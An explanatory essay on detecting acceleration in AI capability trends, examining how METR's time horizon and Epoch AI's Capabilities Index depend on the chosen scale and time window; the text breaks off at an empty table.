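# Detecting acceleration in AI capability and deployment trends, and how the chosen time window affects the answer

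## What acceleration means in a trend

Since about 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown steadily more capable and more widely used. Researchers track both trends with time series such as test scores, revenue, user numbers, miles driven by driverless cars, and computing power. A series accelerates when it grows faster than it did before. To test for acceleration, an analyst must choose a quantity, a scale on which to plot it, and a time window, which is the range of dates used to estimate a growth rate. Analysts who choose differently can study the same AI systems and disagree about whether progress has sped up.

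METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a chart of the length of tasks that models can complete. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that AI researchers and Wall Street investors were studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was tapering off or accelerating. But people use "accelerating" to describe several patterns, which lead to very different expectations for the following year.

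### Level, growth rate and acceleration

An invented series is enough to separate the terms. Suppose someone measures a quantity once a year, starting from 1.

| Year | Level | Gain over the year | Growth factor | Doublings since the start (log₂ of the level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 128 | 96 | 4 | 7 |

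The level is the value at a given date. The growth rate is the pace at which the level changes, and acceleration is a rise in that pace. In absolute terms, this series accelerates every year, since each gain is larger than the one before. In proportional terms, it accelerates only once, after year 3, when it goes from doubling annually to quadrupling annually.

The last column shows the proportional reading clearly. Multiplying a number by a constant factor adds a constant amount to its logarithm, so steady proportional growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a change in the growth factor appears as a bend. The slope is the number of doublings per year, which rises from one before year 3 to two after it. The doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, therefore falls from twelve months to six. A breakpoint is a date at which statisticians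 allow a fitted trend to change slope. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, which is 2 here.

A claim of acceleration is therefore incomplete without a scale. Fast growth alone is also not enough, because a quantity that quadruples every year for a decade does not accelerate on a logarithmic scale.

### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

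Much of the argument about AI capability relies on two measures, one of which is METR's time horizon. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's results. The fitted probability of success is σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon, so the probability is 50% when t equals h. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to do a task that takes a human expert two hours.

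In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combined nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The index uses a statistical model to estimate ability and difficulty together, so an AI model rates as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. The ECI scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

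Analysts express growth in the ECI in points per year and growth in the time horizon as a doubling time. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a slope ratio of roughly 1.9.

Doubling times are compact but hard to picture, and it helps to turn them into yearly factors. If a quantity doubles every d days, a year contains 365/d doublings, and over the year the quantity multiplies by

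2^(365/d).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon doubled every 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025. That is 365/207, or 1.76, doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by 2^1.76, or about 3.4, each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, puts the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. That is 4.1 doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 17.

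The conversion also shows that phrases such as "twice as fast" are ambiguous. Between these two estimates, the number of doublings per year rises by a factor of 2.3, while the yearly growth factor rises by a factor of 5. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of slopes is always a ratio of doublings per year, so here it is 2.3.

### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: y = a + bt, where t is time. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period: y = a·2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential trend, however steep, serves as the baseline of "no acceleration" for the time horizon.

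Growth is superexponential when the doubling time gets shorter, so that the series curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before: nine months, then a little under seven, and so on. The durations add up to 48 months, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in four years. No physical quantity can do that, so the curve must stop fitting the data before the four years are up. The time horizon, however, could in principle become infinite. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do every task that human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have no longest task. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend in the time horizon will turn out to have been faster than exponential. This follows from how the time horizon is defined, and can't be used to predict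 when that might happen.

S-shaped growth begins almost exponentially, then slows and levels off towards a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the early growth rate and m is the midpoint. An analyst with data only from the early part of the curve can fit ceilings of almost any height. METR does not fit one, partly because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings and it has seen no slowing that would show where the ceiling is.

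An exponential fits the models from 2019 to early 2025 well. Kwa and colleagues report that it accounted for at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while straight-line and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They also considered a double exponential, a superexponential curve that includes the ordinary exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse. With only 12 frontier models (the most capable of their time), they judged that the extra flexibility would more likely fit noise than improve a forecast. That seems right for the data they had. But a good exponential fit over six years is weak evidence against a change in the growth rate near the end, because only a few of the points lie there.

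### Four patterns that pass for acceleration

The invented series had doubled every year, so the old trend pointed to 16 at the end of year 4. If the value is 32 instead, the claim that growth has accelerated could mean at least four things.

| What happened in year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading above an unchanged trend | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| One-off jump, then the old slope | 64 | 128 | 256 |
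| Lasting change of slope | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Smooth upward curve | 111 | 512 | about 2,900 |

When noise pushes a run of measurements above trend, the underlying trend doesn't change. The true value in year 4 was 16 and the measurement came out high, but the expected reading a year later is still 32, on the old trend line. In a series that records only the best result so far, this looks like a year of stagnation. Small samples make such runs easy to mistake for acceleration. Kwa and colleagues saw what looked like a faster trend in 2024 and 2025 than over the longer period, but they had only seven frontier models from those years and could not tell whether the difference was noise.

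A one-off jump permanently raises the level of a series but leaves its later growth rate unchanged. If the jump doubles the level, the series stays at twice the value its earlier trend would have given. A new technique can cause such a jump if its easy gains come all at once. One possible example is reinforcement learning, which developers had begun to use to train models to carry out long sequences of actions by rewarding successful outcomes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 might be a single boost from this training, in which case growth would slow once developers had used up the easy gains. On balance, they thought the training was more likely to raise the growth rate.

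The word "acceleration" most naturally means a lasting change of slope, which is the only one of the four that a single breakpoint describes properly. The gap from the old path widens each year. A jump and a slope change can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared different curves on four capability metrics. On three of them, the curve that performed best used one straight line for reasoning models, which produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, and another for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

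On a smooth upward curve, the growth rate rises continuously, so no single date marks the change. AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a curve, with each gain hastening the next. The figures in the table, which come from fitting a parabola to the logarithms of the five readings, show why this case is difficult. The curve is 13% below the slope change after one year, level with it after two, and ahead of it only in the third. An analyst who fits a single breakpoint to such a series will find one, but its date will mean little. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that real accelerations may be more continuous, and that detecting them may need methods designed for that.

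Waiting a year makes it somewhat easier to tell a jump from a slope change, but in the example the two still differ by only a factor of two. METR's uncertainty about a single model can be that large. It estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because much of that error is common to all models. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy, every horizon comes out too long and the slope hardly changes. Even so, one new model will rarely settle which pattern is at work, though several might.

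In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi conceded that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He argued that the company's unreleased models rule out that view.

### Forecasts and safety thresholds

The distinction between a jump and a slope change matters most for extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues work through an example with o1, an OpenAI model of December 2024 whose time horizon was 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would take roughly eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon was only half as long, AI would need one more doubling and reach that point 0.6 years later. If instead the doubling time is twice as long, the delay is 4.8 years. By the same arithmetic,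 a jump that doubles the horizon brings the date forward by about seven months, while a lasting doubling of the slope brings it forward by 2.4 years.

The paper's forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon also depended on the time window. The central estimate was mid-2029 based on the whole trend since 2019. The 2024 and 2025 trend alone put half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, though the paper expresses low confidence in so short a series. METR's current tasks can't be used to tell which trend AI is following at one-month horizons, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

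Developers have also written acceleration into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, has a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That is a slope ratio of 2, and the rule specifies 2018 to 2024 as the time window for the earlier slope. The scale was less clear, because the phrase could mean a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve or in the productivity of researchers. Anthropic issued a clearer definition in version 3.1.

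Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the rate matters because the speed-up determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, and so how long safety work has to catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in its existing models.

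## How the choice of scale changes the shape of a curve

Changing the scale of a chart's vertical axis can change the shape of the curve. A logarithmic scale turns steady doubling into a straight line, and other conversions can make the same data level off. Revenue and miles driven have agreed units, but AI capability does not, so whether it has accelerated depends partly on how researchers built the scale.

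### The curvature rule

Let f(t) be a quantity that changes over time t, and let g be the function that converts it to a new scale. Assume that both are smooth and that g always rises, so a higher value stays higher after the conversion. Then

(g∘f)' = g'(f)·f'

(g∘f)'' = g''(f)·f'² + g'(f)·f''

One prime marks a slope and two mark curvature, which is positive when a curve bends upward. In the second line, g'(f)·f'' is the bend the series already had, enlarged or shrunk by the conversion. The other term, g''(f)·f'², is the bend the conversion adds. It appears whenever g stretches some parts of the scale more than others, and it grows with the square of the series' slope.

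By the first line, a rising series rises on every such scale. Curvature is less robust. Its sign is safe only when g'' is zero, as in a straight-line conversion from minutes to hours or from Celsius to Fahrenheit. For the natural logarithm, the rule becomes

(ln y)'' = y''/y − (y'/y)²

so a growing series bends upward on a logarithmic scale only if y'' is larger than y'²/y. Steady exponential growth sits exactly on that boundary.

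### A benchmark score in percent

Suppose AI models improve steadily and their score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x rises by 1 every six months. Then x is the logit of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

| Half-years | Logit | Score | Gain in percentage points | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | – | 0.05 |
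| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 20 |

When the score s is plotted in percent, its curvature is proportional to s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), which is positive below 50% and negative above it. Progress therefore appears to speed up over the first eighteen months and slow down over the last eighteen. The logit of the same score rises in a straight line, and the odds accelerate throughout. On a logarithmic scale, the score slows down throughout, because its growth factor falls from 2.5 in the first half-year to 1.08 in the last.

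A model that guesses on a test with four options per question scores about 25%, as Epoch AI notes, and errors in the questions can keep the best possible score below 100%. The mix of questions also affects how scores rise. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points might mean that models had become much better at mathematics, or that they had picked up one skill that let them solve 60 similar problems.

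### How the ECI gets its points

The ECI works backwards from scores like these to the ability behind them. Its formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 ECI points should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

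Few models have scores on every benchmark. The paper behind the index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. If an old model and a middling one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark, the middling model's two scores connect the old model to the new one. Epoch AI calls this stitching. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. The fit does not use release dates, so the steady rise of the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

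Benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the ability scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by some factor and divide every slope by it. Epoch AI therefore chose two anchors, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Its earlier paper set the zero at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande, which gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, uses ten points per logit and puts Kimi K2.7 at 0. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a price index for AI services, takes its zero and unit from a science test called GPQA Diamond.

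A scale can have arbitrary anchors and still show acceleration. S. S. Stevens's 1946 typology, which *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies to AI, distinguishes nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only the order of items. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps are also equal amounts, and a ratio scale has a true zero as well. The ECI has no true zero, so its scores can't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a claim of acceleration requires only an interval scale, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* presents the ECI as one on which, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

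Whether that holds depends on σ. Suppose the best models score 50%, 70% and 90% on one benchmark in three successive years. With the logistic formula and a slope of 1, the two steps in ability are 0.85 and 1.35, so progress sped up by a factor of 1.6. If the score instead rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 0% or 100%, the two steps are equal and progress did not speed up. Epoch AI tried both formulas and they fit the data almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. The choice matters less for the whole index than for a single test, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and the two formulas give nearly the same results in the middle of the range.

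On Epoch AI's scale, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. Epoch AI suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump feel smaller, or that its estimates for the oldest models were unreliable.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than the fitted index predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which relies on images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four axes instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. If models improve at different rates on these axes, the slope of a single index depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind it contains.

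### The logarithm of the time horizon

METR's time horizon comes from nearly the same formula, σ(β(log h − log t)), where the logarithm of the horizon h represents ability and the logarithm of the human time t represents difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch AI estimates it from the scores.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line between its ability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon. The line accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), so the two measures are close to showing the same trend on different scales. When the ECI was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a rise from 130 to 150 looks modest on a chart of ECI points but corresponds to about four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in the horizon. A straight line in ECI points therefore becomes a steep upward curve in minutes, and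 all of that curvature comes from the conversion.

On the logarithmic axis, equal steps are equal multiples of human time. METR's formula also treats them as equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a curve whose slope could vary. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The revised model also predicted results on held-out tasks better.

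If Nguyen and Fithian are right, even models that gained ability at a steady pace would cross the flat stretch quickly, so the growth of their time horizon would speed up and then slow down on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially over the years, which they regard as an empirical finding, but their result weakens comparisons between growth at short horizons and growth at long ones.

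### The case that capability has no natural scale

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) is the most thorough critique of all these axes. It separates the link between a measurement and the thing measured from the link between that thing and what people care about. For example, a maths test score reflects skill at answering such questions, and that skill is related to being good at maths. Even if both links are loose, the better mathematician will probably score higher, but claims about the size of a gap need both links to be almost exact. Few people would say that someone who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4.

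Chess ratings avoid the problem because they are built from the odds of winning, and being good at chess is almost the same as winning. Lewis argues that this approach doesn't work for AI. If every benchmark had the same slope, the index would be a proper interval scale, but its unit would be the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which need not rise linearly with ability at real work. If each benchmark could instead have a curve of any rising shape, the model would fit the data better, but the scores would only rank AI systems. The ECI lies between these extremes, and Lewis thinks it has the faults of both.

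Lewis argues against the time horizon by reduction to absurdity. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes (an earlier estimate was 320) and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions would exceed all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. This is true of any exponential, because growth over slightly more than one doubling time always exceeds all the growth before it. The argument is a good reason not to read capability off a linear axis in minutes, but it does not apply to a logarithmic axis.

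Lewis argues that the logarithm works because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty relative to their ability. METR found, for example, that engineers who maintained its code completed tasks from that code about ten times faster than outside testers did, though few would call them ten times more capable. On this view, the exponential in METR's chart comes from how long people take, and AI ability has risen roughly in a straight line. Lewis also shows that the logarithm of the horizon tracks the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, which rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon.

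### A possible shared artefact

The ECI and the time horizon both appear to have grown faster since 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of acceleration. Lewis suspects that both axes have a kink in the same place. By the curvature rule, a steady series bends if the conversion itself bends, which might happen wherever researchers joined an old set of tests to a new one.

METR's shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, come mainly from a collection of single-step software actions, and most of the rest come from a collection of longer projects. A long project needs many steps to go right in a row, so a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the success rate. If a task has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. METR's formula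 gives each model a single slope across both collections, so a steady improvement in reliability might look faster once models had outgrown the short tasks. Lewis found that progress in the raw score sped up near the boundary between the two collections. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task lowers its horizon by about 25%, which also suggests that one slope does not suit both collections.

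For the ECI, the join lies between older benchmarks and the many that appeared from 2024 onwards, which concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and are especially good at these tasks. Lewis calculated that the newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's earlier fitting method used to restrain extreme values. If the index wrongly counted all of this extra steepness as ability, it would show a slope ratio of 1.5 to 2 even without any acceleration, close to the ratio of about 1.9 that Epoch AI reports.

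But the ECI fits a separate slope to each benchmark to avoid this mistake, so steeper benchmarks alone should not bend its curve. The criticism must therefore depend on the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve shape, or on a shift in the mix of skills tested. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive and grants that the same pattern would appear if model progress really had accelerated while benchmarks became more discriminating. WeirdML, a single benchmark that avoids the problem of joining old tests to new ones, showed no acceleration, but one benchmark with a shallow slope is weak evidence.

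### What survives a change of scale

Epoch AI accepts that the absolute slope of the ECI means nothing and defends only relative changes in it. The choice of anchors does not affect these relative changes. If Epoch AI had set the anchors at 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150, growth of 8 and then 15 points a year would have become 0.4 and then 0.75, and the ratio of the slopes would still be about 1.9. But a different link function σ would stretch the scale unevenly, which can change the ratio.

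An abrupt change of pace still shows up after a change of scale if the slopes are measured close to the breakpoint. Converting a series f to a scale g changes its slope to g'(f)·f'. The series has almost the same value just before and just after the breakpoint, so g'(f) is almost the same too and cancels in the ratio of the two slopes. A sudden doubling of pace therefore appears as a doubling on every smooth scale, provided the measurements are close enough to the breakpoint. Suppose ability rises by 1 a year for two years and by 2 a year for the next two, going from 0 to 2 to 6, and is plotted as ln(1 + ability). Averaged over two years on each side, the slope ratio is 0.77, an apparent slowdown. Over half a year on each side it is 1.6, and it approaches 2 as the time window shrinks. A gradual curve has no breakpoint to measure around, and a different scale can straighten it.

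In practice the protection is limited, because only a few frontier models appear in any half-year. Analysts therefore fit slopes over years, where the scale matters again. The cancellation also fails if the scale and the data have a kink at the same point, as Lewis alleges.

Agreement between independently built scales would answer that charge better, as long as they agree on more than the ranking of models. *Messier* (2026) pools records of individual test runs by AI agents and fits its own ability scale to them, using the same slope for every task. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's across 74 models, which supports the order of models on the ECI. But a rank correlation stays the same however a scale is stretched, provided the order of models is kept, so it can't show whether either scale has equal steps. The straight-line fit between the ECI and the logarithm of the time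 horizon is stronger evidence because it also compares the sizes of gaps, though both measures rely on logistic curves and may be distorted in the same way. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

Another response is to measure outcomes instead of general ability. The same essay objects less to quantities with their own units, such as an agent's profits, the time people save with AI help, or METR's time horizon. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because a dollar of revenue or a lost job matters in itself and needs no theory of intelligence. But these measures arrive late and are only loosely connected to capability. While horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20%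 loss to a 20% gain. Revenue also depends on prices and the number of users, so it can show that AI's commercial importance is growing faster without showing whether the models are improving faster.

To detect acceleration, I would put most weight on an abrupt change that appears on several scales, if those scales have no tests in common and none of their tests changed at that time.

Ideally, a set of benchmarks would stay fixed from well before the change until well after it, but benchmarks rarely remain useful for that long.

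### Must time horizons grow superexponentially?

A different argument is that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so if a finite level of ability is enough for this, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before AI reaches that level.

An invented formula shows how the time horizon could accelerate without any acceleration in ability. Let A be ability, let A* be the level that suffices for every task, and let the horizon in hours be A/(A* − A). Suppose ability rises by 1% of A* each month. The horizon is one hour when A is half of A*. It takes 17 months to double to two hours, and the next four doublings take 13, 9, 5 and 3 months. The horizon becomes infinite 50 months after the one-hour mark. The acceleration comes entirely from converting ability into hours, so an upward bend in METR's chart would not prove that AI had begun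 to speed up AI research.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds this possibility into its forecasts. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes an April 2025 model. One of the model's methods extends METR's trend until AI can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. A later version has a parameter, d, for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Growth is exponential if d is 1 and superexponential if d is below 1. When the inputs to research grow steadily, all the remaining doublings together take 1/(1 − d) times as long as the first of them. This multiple is 12.5 for d = 0.92 and infinite for d = 1.

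The forecasts depend heavily on this number. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising d from its default of 0.92 to 1 moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Under more aggressive assumptions, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* objects that the argument is partly circular. If superintelligence requires superexponential growth, one could equally conclude that the present trajectory doesn't lead to superintelligence. A superintelligence also doesn't need an infinite horizon. It might succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person thousands or millions of years and still fail at longer ones, in which case exponential growth would eventually reach that level.

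The same essay treats a second argument, which doesn't rely on infinity, more favorably. Going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks may take a bigger jump in skill than going from one week to ten weeks, because someone who can do a week's work well can often do a year's by stringing weeks together. This seems plausible for people, and employers use week-long trials to choose staff for jobs that last years. But AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. METR's tasks also resemble work trials more than ordinary work, so by the time AI can handle a real week of work, its measured horizon may already be several months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, raised the opposite possibility, that each doubling could get harder because tasks beyond 12 or 48 hours require kinds of planning that shorter tasks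 never test.

The second argument can in principle be checked, because it implies that difficulty, plotted against the logarithm of human time, should flatten out as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, but above that difficulty rose almost in a straight line. METR's tasks therefore show no sign so far of the flattening the argument predicts, but they are far too short to rule it out, since the argument is about tasks that take weeks and years.

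## How the choice of period changes the measured growth rate

Analysts using the same logarithmic scale can measure very different growth rates for the time horizon if their data begin or end on different dates. METR's published doubling times range from about three months to about seven, depending mainly on which years' models are included.

### METR's doubling time by start date

Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time by ordinary least squares. They plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The first two rows below come from their paper, and the other three come from the table that METR (2026) published with *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last column projects each rate one year ahead, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in the same METR table.

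| Models included | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 (166–240) | 1.76 | 3.4 | 18 hours |
| 2023 to early 2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 | 2.12 | 4.4 | 23 hours |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 | 1.86 | 3.6 | 19 hours |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 (107–161) | 2.79 | 6.9 | 37 hours |
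| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 | 4.12 | 17 | 93 hours |

Projections from the slowest and fastest of the January 2026 rates differ by a factor of 4.8 after one year and 23 after two. At two years, the slowest rate gives about 70 hours, less than two working weeks, and the fastest gives about 1,600 hours, most of a working year.

METR's interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes both 196 and 89 days. METR calculates its intervals by redrawing tasks and test runs at random and refitting the line each time. The intervals therefore show how much the answer might change with different tasks, but not how much it would change with a different start date or if developers had released different models.

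Two estimates of the doubling time from mid-2025 also differed. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave about four months (roughly 120 days) since 2024. In August, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically. METR's figure is shorter than either of the yearly figures. The reason could be a jump in the horizon between the two years, which only a line fitted across both years would include, or a difference in method.

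The choice of period also affects forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run growth rate implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because the recent rate might be faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative. The estimate was weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seemed, because it was consistent with both slower and faster growth. Starting from METR's revised figure of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, two and a half months of growth gives 6.4 hours with a doubling time of 196 days and about 9 hours with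 a doubling time of 89 days. Both are within METR's interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### What a short window costs

A short window should catch a change of pace quickly, but it makes the slope much less certain. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is a model's release date, t̄ is the average release date and yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of the model's horizon. Suppose each point lies above or below the true line by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the slope, which measures its typical error, is then σ/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

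Now spread the models evenly over a window of W years, with n models a year. The window contains nW models, and dates spread evenly over W years have a variance of W²/12. The sum under the root is therefore about nW³/12, which gives

standard error ≈ σ·√(12/(nW³)).

Suppose an analyst has data on six models a year, with a scatter of half a doubling, so that a typical horizon is a factor of 1.4 above or below the trend line. This scatter is reasonable for METR's data, since METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measure, puts the usual error on one model at about a factor of two in each direction. The standard error of the measured growth rate is then 0.25 doublings a year for a two-year window and 0.7 for a one-year window. If the true rate is two doublings a year, an analyst with two years of data will usually measure a doubling time between 147 and 242 days. With one year of data,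 the analyst could easily get anything from 108 to about 600 days.

The window length enters as a cube because shortening the window reduces precision in two ways. Halving the window leaves half as many points, which multiplies the standard error by 1.4, and spreads them over half the time, which doubles the standard error again. Together the two effects multiply it by 2.8. More frequent releases can compensate, but to measure the rate as precisely in one year as in two, an analyst would need 48 frontier models a year instead of six.

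The formula supports the caution of Kwa and colleagues (2025). On their full set of tasks, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, or 2.6 doublings a year, compared with 1.8 for the whole period. The difference of 0.8 doublings a year is barely more than one standard error for a one-year window. An exploratory analysis that excluded the shortest tasks gave a doubling time of about three months for the 2024 models.

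By January 2026, the window since 2024 was nearly two years long and the measured rate was 4.1 doublings a year. On the same assumptions, that is about eight standard errors above the long-run rate, so random scatter between models no longer plausibly explains the gap. The calculation assumes that each model's error is independent. An error common to all models would not change the slope, but one that affects only the recent models would, and the formula does not account for it.

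### What a long window costs

Long windows give precise averages, but an average can hide a change. Suppose growth runs at two doublings a year and then switches permanently to four. If a fraction f of the window lies after the switch, a straight line fitted to the whole window has a slope of

2 + 2(3f² − 2f³).

The expression in brackets is close to zero when f is small, so a recent change has little effect on the line. The table uses the same scatter and number of models as before.

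| Window | Standard error | Rate measured one year after the switch | Rate measured two years after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
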